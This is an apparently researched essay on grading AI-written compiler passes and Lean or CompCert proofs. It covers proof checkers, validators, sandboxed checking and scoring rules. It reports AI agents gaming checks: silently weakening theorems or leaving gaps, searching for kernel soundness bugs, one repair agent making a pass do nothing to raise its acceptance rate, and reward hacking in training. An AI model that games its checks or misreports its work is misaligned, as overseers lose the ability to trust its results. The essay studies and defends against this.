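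Line counts roughly indicate how long an audit takes, but not how likely it is to succeed. An assembly printer can be long and still easy to check, because a reader can compare each instruction with the processor's manual and test it separately. The code for memory copies is harder to check, since its correctness depends on combinations of sizes, alignments and registers. Omissions are harder still, because there is no wrong line to find. Axon's machine model was missing the rule about x18, and a reader of CertiBlock's code would have seen no sign that a costume's number can be visible. To find such mistakes, an auditor needs an independent list of what should be there, such as the operating system's register conventions or a catalogue of everything a Scratch player can observe.

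## What changes when the AI is optimising for acceptance?

Trust in a proof assistant depends partly on who writes the proofs. Coq's developers keep a list of critical bugs and record whether somebody could trigger each one by accident. Monniaux and Boulmé consider the risk to CompCert small partly because they assume its designers would never trigger such a bug on purpose. That assumption is reasonable for human compiler authors, but a coding agent may keep revising its work until a grader accepts it.

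### Accident and search

Suppose that one in a million wrong submissions happens to get through a flaw in the grader's tools. If somebody submits a single wrong pass by mistake, the grader will almost certainly catch it. But if an agent makes n independent attempts, each with probability q of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is one in a million, the probability that at least one of 100,000 independent attempts succeeds is almost 10%. A real agent reads the error messages and adjusts, so its attempts aren't independent and it may need far fewer.

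Such a search doesn't require any intention to deceive. Trivet, for example, keeps asking its model for another attempt until Lean accepts a proof or time runs out. Training can have the same effect over a longer period, because developers who reward a model whenever a checker accepts its output also reinforce any output that got through because of a flaw in the checker. The other safeguards are weaker too. Rinard read none of Axon's optimisation code, so he could not have spotted anything suspicious, and an agent can often run the tests before it submits.

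In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. They count all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. An earlier version of the reference recommended the strictest checks only for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. The current version adds "unaligned AI" to the list.

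Deliberate searches with AI uncovered several bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026. A release on 22 July fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a different bug. The developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says they published a fix within an hour of receiving a small proof of a false statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) mentions three kernel soundness issues, apparently including these two, found through adversarial testing with AI.

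An AI optimising for acceptance could also target code outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a faulty library function. The security company came across the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Reviews like this also help graders, because Lean's developers can fix the bugs that people report.

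There appears to be no published case of a model exploiting a kernel bug, unprompted, to get a compiler pass accepted. Rute (2025) told other Lean users in December that AI systems had rarely exploited quirks of Lean, though this was before the discoveries of the following summer. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a bet on whether models trained on Lean proofs will cheat in this way. The author betting that they will points out that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, regularly produces models that cheat. He also suggests that such cheating may already have happened, but offers no evidence.

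### Proving an easier theorem

There is better evidence for a simpler problem, in which the agent proves something other than what the grader wanted. Rinard's agent did this mainly during difficult proofs, by weakening theorems, adding assumptions or leaving gaps with `sorry`, Lean's keyword for a missing proof. In the soundness theorem for a validator, an added assumption might exclude programs with loops, or a weaker conclusion might cover only runs that finish. Either change would make the theorem easier to prove while still leaving it looking like a soundness theorem.

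Rinard's agent explained its compromises, but Paraskevopoulou's made one silently. When it found that the compiled program could take fewer steps than the source program, it removed the bound on steps from the theorem and put a zero where the proof needed a number of steps. She calls such silent changes the most concerning behaviour she observed. The agent also left two gaps in the proof that relied on the false assumption that certain variables were always different. It later corrected the proof, but if she had accepted it with the gaps, the false assumption would have gone unnoticed.

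Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns of the same problem in mathematics, where models sometimes replace a question with an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent. An automated grader can't tell an honest compromise from an attempt to cheat, and an explanation in the agent's notes doesn't help if nobody reads it.

Paraskevopoulou discovered the missing bound while working on the top-level theorem, presumably because its proof needed the bound. This suggests that if the grader fixes the top-level theorem, the agent can be free to change the intermediate results, because a result that is too weak will leave the final proof incomplete. But no later proof would expose a weakened top-level theorem, so the grader has to protect that statement and every definition it uses.

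### What the agent is allowed to write

If the agent writes only the oracle, it supplies data to a checker it can't change. The soundness theorem covers every possible program and certificate, including the worst one an agent could find in a billion attempts. For mistakes the theorem covers, q is zero however often the agent tries.

The AI's search can still find errors in the definitions the theorem relies on. For example, an agent rewarded for fast code might have discovered that it could save an instruction by relying on CompCert-KVX's mistaken rule for speculative loads, without knowing that the rule was wrong.

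The grader has more to examine if the agent also writes parts of the checking system:

| The agent writes | The grader must examine | A bad submission could |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle | Nothing in the submission | Exploit existing errors in the trusted base |
| The oracle, the validator and its proof | Whether the theorem is unchanged and the proof is valid for the code that runs | Also exploit errors in the proof tools, or reject nearly everything |
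| All of these and the semantics | Every definition that the theorem uses | Also make the theorem true but meaningless |

A grader can accept an agent's validator without understanding its code if the theorem and the semantics are fixed, although the validator may still reject too much to be useful.

If the agent also writes the semantics, even a valid soundness proof may guarantee nothing. Under Leroy's definition, the compiled program has to match the source program's behaviour only if the source program is safe. If the semantics allowed every program to go wrong, no program would be safe, so any program would refine any other. A validator that accepted everything would then be provably sound. A real mistake would probably be less obvious, such as a single operation wrongly listed as undefined.

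Axon's agent wrote all of these parts. It produced the first version of the source language's semantics from one prompt and updated it as the language grew. A grader who adopted Axon would need to audit those definitions once. New optimisations would then belong in the first row of the table, as long as the agent couldn't alter anything else.

### Conditions for accepting a proof

Liao and colleagues use four conditions to decide whether Trivet accepts a model's proof that a transformation is correct. They cover most of the documented ways in which agents have settled for less:

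| Condition | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepts the proof | Invalid reasoning | The kernel may have a bug |
| The proof contains no `sorry` or `admit` | Gaps in the submitted proof | An imported file may have a gap |
| The proof uses only standard axioms | Assumptions declared as axioms, and gaps in imported files | The theorem itself may have an extra assumption |
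| The definitions and the theorem are unchanged | Weaker conclusions and extra assumptions | The original theorem may be wrong |

The axiom condition covers unfinished proofs in imported files because Lean treats every use of `sorry` as an axiom and can list all the axioms a theorem depends on. The editor's mark for a proved theorem isn't enough, since it appears even when the proof relies on an unfinished result elsewhere.

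Trivet's prompt also forbids the model to change the theorem or the definitions, but Trivet doesn't rely on the model to obey. Trivet skips the axiom check for counterexamples because the model supplies only numbers and so cannot add an axiom.

Comparing a theorem's text isn't enough to check that the theorem hasn't changed, because an imported file can change the meaning of a word or symbol in it. Comparator, a tool that Lean's developers built for judging AI proofs in competitions, therefore also compares the definitions. In the process that Reservoir's *Comparator* describes, the grader writes a file with the theorem and a list of permitted axioms, and the agent submits a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports them to a simpler format and checks that every definition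 used in the statement is the same in both. Finally, it passes the submission's proofs to Lean's kernel.

The sandbox is necessary because a Lean proof can include programs that run while Lean builds the file. These programs could alter the grader's copy of the theorem, so the grader must not build the submission outside the sandbox beforehand. Searching for forbidden words doesn't offer the same protection. Hatfield (2026) described a project that rejected proofs containing any of 19 such words and also checked their axioms. Johan Commelin replied in the same discussion that Comparator was the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs.

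Comparator can also run nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, and Coq's `coqchk` provides some independent checking too. An accidental error is unlikely to get past two independent kernels, but an agent could deliberately search for a flaw in each. The bug behind the Collatz "disproof" also affected Comparator when it used only Lean's own kernel. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Kumar combined it in a single proof with an unrelated nanoda bug, which developers had only just patched. A grader should therefore keep both kernels up to date and recheck stored proofs after a patch. With a fixed validator, the grader has only one proof to recheck, and no agent has had a chance to tamper with it.

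Users also need to check that an agent's validator runs the same code that was proved correct. Lean lets a developer prove a theorem about one version of a function and run a faster version in its place. This is useful for honest developers, but the theorem then doesn't apply to the code that runs. According to Reservoir, a tool called SafeVerify doesn't detect such replacements, so users may want to search the source code for them and ban them.

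### Running the oracle separately

The accept-or-reject design works only if the oracle can't interfere with the validator. In CompCert they are part of the same OCaml program, and OCaml's type system normally prevents one part of a program from corrupting another. But some OCaml features bypass this protection, such as direct memory access and calls to C code. Monniaux and Boulmé checked that CompCert hardly uses them. A grader can't assume the same about an oracle whose code nobody has read.

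It is safer to run the oracle as a separate process that passes its output to the validator in a file. The grader can then restrict the oracle's access to files and the network, and limit its time and memory. The validator should read the file only after the oracle has stopped. For example, the July bug that Hulin found didn't affect people who used Comparator, because an attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as Lean's kernel.

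The validator must treat the file as plain data. Lean's compiled files are unsuitable because Lean loads them directly into memory and follows whatever pointers they contain. Comparator's developers generally avoid loading them for this reason. OCaml's built-in format for saving data also bypasses the type system. A simple text format is safer if the validator's parser checks each item and builds the data itself.

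The parser doesn't even have to read the file correctly, as long as it can't damage the rest of the program. Suppose the oracle writes a program C, but the parser misreads it as D. The validator then checks D. If it accepts, and the compiler continues with the same D in memory, the result is still a refinement of S, just as if the oracle had proposed D. The mistake becomes dangerous only if the compiler reads the file again and gets a different program.

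Memory errors are a more serious threat. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked it to look for security flaws. The agent ran the program on about 105 million generated inputs overnight and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. It also found that the unverified code for reading archives could crash on a tiny file that listed an enormous size for its contents.

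A validator written in Lean would depend on the same runtime and would also read files from an untrusted source. Its parser should therefore check any declared size against the actual file size before reserving memory, and the grader should treat a crash as a rejection. The sandbox can also have flaws, and Comparator's instructions include a workaround for a known vulnerability in the sandbox it currently uses.

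### Who may edit the checker?

If the grader never changes the validator, some good passes will never be accepted. Axon's checker initially rejected correct certificates for moving constants out of loops because it couldn't handle comparisons with a constant on the left. But if an agent may edit the checker, it can get a rejected pass accepted by changing either the pass or the checker. The grader may then have to repeat the audit after every edit to the checker.

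One reply is that edits to the validator are safe if the agent proves the same soundness theorem again. Any validator that satisfies the theorem accepts only refinements, however it works and even if the agent changed it solely to get one pass accepted. The grader can use a tool to confirm that the theorem and its definitions are unchanged instead of reading the new code.

This reply is mostly right, but every new proof is another submission that might exploit a bug in the kernel. The proof must also apply to the code that runs. Axon's checker, for example, has one version for proofs and another for execution, so after an edit the agent must also re-prove that the two are equivalent. The theorem can still hold after an edit that makes the checker stricter, so the checker might start rejecting passes it used to accept.

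The grader can avoid this last problem by leaving the old checker alone and adding an extension:

```
validate_new(S, C, cert) =
    validate_old(S, C, cert) or extension(S, C, cert)
```

If the old checker and the extension are both sound, so is the combination, and it accepts everything the old checker accepted. The agent only has to prove the extension sound, and the grader can remove the extension if a problem appears later. The drawback is duplication. If Axon's agent had added support for general expressions as a separate extension, it would have had to repeat much of the checker's code.

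The reply fails when an optimisation requires new semantics, because the theorem then uses different definitions even if its text is the same. Changes to an intermediate language are manageable if the grader keeps the whole-compiler theorem fixed, because that theorem refers only to the source and assembly languages. The agent can then redefine the intermediate language and repair the proofs.

Changes to the machine model need a new audit. For example, to make Axon process several numbers with one instruction, an agent must first add that instruction to the model. Axon's inaccurate rounding of combined multiplications and additions shows the risk. The proofs all succeeded because the source language and the machine model contained the same mistake.

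## What should the grade measure besides correctness?

A pass that returns every program unchanged can get a perfect score from a validator, which correctly accepts each result because every program refines itself. Rinard deliberately built two such passes, one with certificates and one with a full proof, to start the version of Axon in which he compared the two approaches. An agent can produce something similar without being asked, because leaving a difficult program unchanged is an easy way to avoid a rejection.

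Acceptance also covers only the runs that the validator has checked. A pass whose output it accepted for 1,000 programs may still produce wrong output for the next one. This does little harm if the validator stays in the compiler, as it does in Axon. But if the pass ships without the validator, users get only a well-tested pass.

### Four measurements

Suppose a grader runs a pass on N programs that its author has not seen. These four measurements describe most of what a user would notice:

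| Measurement | Definition | Result for a do-nothing pass |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Number of accepted outputs divided by N | 100% |
| Improvement on accepted programs | Average reduction in their running time | None |
| Checking time | Time the validator adds to compilation | Often as long as for a useful pass |
| Behaviour on rejection | Whether the compiler keeps the input or stops | Never matters |

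Measuring a pass by itself can underestimate its benefit. When Rinard used unreachable code elimination, dead assignment elimination and constant propagation without Axon's other optimisations, they did not change the speed of the compiled programs. He had expected this, because compiler optimisations prepare the code for one another. A fairer test compares the complete compiler with and without the new pass.

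Whether the checking time is acceptable depends on how often people run the compiled program. Axon's optimisations add about 102 seconds, only part of it checking, to the compilation of the large hydrodynamics kernel, but they save about 191 seconds on every run. The first run therefore saves more time than the optimisations added to compilation. If the program did a hundredth of the work, it would take 54 runs to make up the extra compile time.

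### Two scoring rules, two winners

Consider 100 test programs that each take 10 seconds without the pass. If the validator rejects an output, the compiler keeps the original program. The figures are invented:

| Pass | Accepted | Time per accepted program | Total time for all 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 60 | 7 s | 60 × 7 + 40 × 10 = 820 s |
| Cautious | 95 | 9 s | 95 × 9 + 5 × 10 = 905 s |
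| Do-nothing | 100 | 10 s | 100 × 10 = 1,000 s |

A grader who scores by acceptance rate ranks the do-nothing pass first and the aggressive pass last. Scoring by total running time reverses the order. The cautious pass saves 95 seconds in total, and the aggressive pass saves 3 seconds per accepted program, so the aggressive pass saves more if the validator accepts at least 32 of its outputs.

Scoring only the improvement on accepted programs is no better. A pass that halved the running time of one program and failed on the other 99 would beat all three, even though the total would still be 995 seconds.

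Total time is therefore the most sensible of these rules if the compiler can continue after a rejection. If it has to stop, as in CompCert's register allocation, the aggressive pass leaves 40 programs uncompiled. Most users would then prefer the cautious pass, and some would not tolerate even its five failures. If the test programs have very different running times, the grader can average the speed-up ratios instead, so that one long-running program doesn't dominate the result.

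### Why did the validator reject it?

A rejection can mean that the transformation is wrong, the certificate is wrong, or the checker is too weak to confirm a correct certificate. All three occurred when Rinard had Axon tested on random programs in 2026.

The register allocator, for example, made a real mistake with code like this:

```
a := n + 5
x := 7
s := s + a
```

No later instruction reads `x`, so `x` is never live. The allocator therefore treated `x` as if it could not conflict with any other variable, and sometimes gave it the same register as a variable that was still needed. If `x` and `a` share a register here, the second line overwrites `a`, so no certificate can justify this allocation.

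The pass that fuses a multiplication with the following addition had a faulty certificate, although the compiled program would have been correct. If a jump leads to the fused instruction, the corresponding path in the original program should end at the multiplication. The certificate's path ended one instruction later, at the addition.

Finally, the checker's rule for normalizing floating-point additions moved any multiplication to the right-hand side. In `a * b + c * d`, both sides are multiplications, so the rule swapped them each time it ran. Two equal expressions could end up in opposite orders, and the checker treated them as different.

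The compiled program runs equally fast in all three cases, because the compiler discards the optimisation, but the grader should respond to each case differently. A wrong transformation is evidence against the pass, since it would have produced wrong code if left unchecked. A wrong certificate loses speed that its author can often recover with a small repair. If the checker is too weak, the fault is in the grader's own tool, and marking the pass down for it encourages authors to avoid useful optimisations. Rinard points out that a weak checker doesn't always need fixing, since a rare case may not be worth the work.

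A grader can start looking for the cause by running the original and transformed programs on the same inputs. In a language like Axon's, where even errors have defined results, different results mean the transformation is wrong. If the results agree, the grader can test the certificate's claims during those runs, since an equation that fails even once is false. If the claims hold too, the checker may be too weak, or the certificate may leave out a fact that the checker needs. A general equivalence checker or a new AI-written proof can then help settle whether the transformation is correct.

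### Random tests of Axon

Rinard's tests were part of ACDC (Automated Certificate Detection and Correction), a system in which a coding agent tests Axon and repairs what it finds. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 wrote all of ACDC, including the test scripts and the prompts for the repair agents. ACDC tests for 30 minutes, repairs everything it found, and repeats until the tests find nothing new. For certificates, it stops only after eight clean rounds in a row.

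| Part tested | Random inputs | Problems found | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine model and assembly printer | 8,200 instruction sequences | 6,760 sequences exposed a defect | 5 |
| Parser and source-code printer | 13,770,000 programs | Every program failed to parse | 4 |
| Optimisations and checker: new programs | 4,800 programs | 27 combinations of pass and failed condition | 13 |
| Optimisations and checker: variables scrambled | 5,398 programs | 1 new rejection | 1 |
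| Optimisations and checker: dead or harmless code added or removed | 3,758 programs | None | 0 |

The first two rows show the inputs before any repairs, and the other rows include the clean rounds.

To test the machine model, ACDC generated sequences of 6 to 32 instructions. It ran each one on the processor and in an executable version of the model, which the agent had proved equivalent to the original, and compared the results. The defects it found led to five repairs, of which three changed the printer, one changed the model and one changed both. In one defect, the printer ignored the registers specified for a bitwise operation and always printed the same register. In another, the model compared floating-point numbers as if their bits were integers, which reverses the order of two negative numbers. A further 4,600 sequences exposed no defects.

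The 82% failure rate came from testing random instructions, not Axon's output, so it does not show how often Axon miscompiled programs. A compiler that always used the register the printer had assumed would never have triggered the first defect. The parser failures were also less serious than they look. The agent had apparently never tested the parser with the program that prints source code, and the two used different rules for declaring several variables. Fixing this revealed three more mismatches. After the repairs, ACDC printed and parsed 18,075,000 programs without a mismatch.

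Eight of the 14 repairs for certificate rejections changed the checker and its soundness proof. The other six changed an optimisation or the code that generates its certificates. Going by Rinard's descriptions, only the register allocator's rejections came from a wrong transformation, so the other 13 repairs concerned correct transformations. Five of those 13 dealt with faulty certificates, if we include a pass whose certificate described a different original program from the one the pass had received. These figures count causes, not rejected programs, and the distribution could be very different for another compiler.

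At standard prices, successful repair sessions for the checker cost an average of $14.66 and took 51 minutes, while those for the passes cost $5.21 and took 30 minutes. The largest checker repair cost $43.54. It made the checker ignore unreachable code, and the agent had to prove that the checker would never skip reachable code.

Two of the repairs illustrate the problem with acceptance rates. The pass that moves constants out of loops produced a false certificate when the program could bypass the place where the pass had put the constant. Although the transformation was correct, the agent made the pass detect such cases, leave the program unchanged and submit a certificate for doing nothing, instead of fixing the original certificate. Rinard calls this an engineering decision. It didn't slow the compiled code, because Axon had been discarding the optimisation anyway, but it raised the acceptance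 rate without benefiting the user. In the other repair, the agent restricted the fusion of multiplications and additions to cases where the program uses the product only once.

### Did the agent game its tests?

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way success is measured instead of doing the task. Axon's agent might have done this by fitting the compiler to its development benchmarks, the Livermore kernels, and the repair agent might have done it by fitting its repairs to the programs that had failed. Rinard found no evidence of systematic reward hacking in either case and concluded that the defects in Axon were isolated.

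Rinard bases this on three observations. Axon needed only a modest number of repairs to handle new random inputs, whereas a compiler that worked only on its benchmarks should have kept failing in new ways. With several exceptions, the repairs changed separate pieces of code, which suggests that each fixed a separate defect. He also examined every repair's code and found no special treatment of particular tests.

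The evidence is fairly strong for correctness and for rejections. In the last campaign, 3,758 programs produced no new rejection. If we treat them as independent, the rate of new rejections for programs from that generator is below about 1 in 1,250 at 95% confidence. But the last two campaigns both altered programs from the first generator, so all three campaigns could miss the same kinds of code. A few rounds without new findings can also mislead. In the first campaign, rounds five to seven found nothing new, but round eight exposed another faulty certificate.

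The tests are much weaker evidence about usefulness. Suppose an optimisation recognised only the patterns in the Livermore kernels and left all other code unchanged. It would be fitted to its benchmarks, but random programs would never produce a rejection for ACDC to report. Rinard's reading of the code makes such blatant special treatment less likely in the parts he examined. A direct test would measure how much Axon speeds up programs that the agent didn't see during development.

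Rinard also cautions that Axon's language is small and that the results may not carry over to other compilers or newer agents. Another run with the same agent might produce different repairs.

### Using the verdict to train a model

When developers use a grade as a training reward, the model learns whatever raises the grade. In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to do the work of LLVM's `instcombine` pass, which makes thousands of kinds of local simplification. The model receives a function and writes an optimised version, and Alive2, the solver-based equivalence checker, compares the two.

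Before the model was trained, Alive2 verified 73.2% of its outputs on 4,386 test functions, but 56.8% of all outputs were copies of the input. `instcombine` could change every function in the test set, so copying always missed an opportunity. Only 16.4% of the outputs were both new and verified, and 1.2% were faster than the input by the researchers' estimates.

The first reward was

r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b.

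Here t is 1 if the answer has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 verifies it, and m is 1 if it exactly matches `instcombine`'s output. Each is otherwise 0. The last term, b, is a score from 0 to 1 for textual similarity to `instcombine`'s output. For answers in the right format, this gives:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Not verified | 1 + b |
| Verified copy of the input | 2 + b |
| Verified and identical to `instcombine`'s output | 4 |

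Fang and colleagues say they reward similarity to `instcombine`'s output partly to discourage the model from returning its input unchanged. A copy usually resembles the desired output somewhat, but it can't earn the full 4 points if `instcombine` would have changed the function. It still earns more than any attempt that fails verification, so a model that often makes mistakes may do better by copying.

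After a first round of training with this reward, the share of verified outputs fell from 73.2% to 50.1%, but the code became faster on average because the model was now attempting real optimisations. A grader who looked only at the verified share would have concluded that the training had failed. The researchers then used the model's failed attempts and Alive2's error messages to train it to diagnose and correct its mistakes. Further training with rewards for correct diagnoses and correct code raised the verified share to 89.5%.

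The last stage used a different reward, based on the speed-up u over the unoptimised code:

r = 0 if Alive2 does not verify the output or u ≤ 1,

r = min(1, (u − 1) / (U − 1))^γ otherwise.

U is a speed-up that `instcombine` exceeds on about a fifth of the training functions. γ is greater than 1, which favours large improvements. With U = 3 and γ = 2, for example, a speed-up of 2 earns 0.25 and a speed-up of 3 earns the full point. A copy has a speed-up of 1, so it now earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer. The reward also no longer depends on similarity to `instcombine`, so the model is free to find something better.

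Alive2 verified 89.9% of the final model's outputs, and only 1.5% of all outputs were copies. When the unoptimised code replaced any output that failed verification, the functions ran 2.30 times as fast on average (geometric mean), compared with 2.39 times for `instcombine`. The model's code was faster than `instcombine`'s for 20.1% of the functions, slower for 22.6% and equally fast for the rest. Choosing the faster version of each function gave a 17% improvement over `instcombine` alone.

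These speeds are estimates, however, because Fang and colleagues added up LLVM's cost for each instruction and did not run the code. The sum counts an instruction inside a loop once, however many times the loop runs, so a model trained much harder on this reward could learn to lower the estimate without making programs faster. They also found a couple of test cases in which Alive2 gave the wrong verdict, probably because of its limit on loop iterations. They consider such mistakes rare here because `instcombine` doesn't make complex changes to loops and their reward doesn't encourage such changes.

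If developers use the verifier only as a filter, it doesn't train the model to optimise well. Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, trained a model on the output of Wyvern, a hand-written optimiser that delays calculating a function's arguments until the function needs them. They used Alive2 only after training, to reject wrong outputs and ask for new ones. They observed no incorrect results, but the model optimised no more functions than Wyvern in any benchmark, and usually fewer. The compiled programs took 97% longer on average than Wyvern's, though some slow benchmarks account for much of the gap, and 9.8% of the programs were faster. The two projects used different models and optimisations, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to the reward alone.

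Developers can also reward speed without a verifier. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with a reward that combined test results with speed relative to gcc -O3. Its code passed the tests 96.0% of the time and was on average 1.47 times as fast as gcc's. gcc -O3 is a much harder baseline to beat than unoptimised code, but the tests cover only some inputs. Fang and colleagues note that the model's accuracy falls to zero without gcc's optimised code in its prompt. The model could therefore pass the tests by copying that code, and only the reward for speed favours improving on it.
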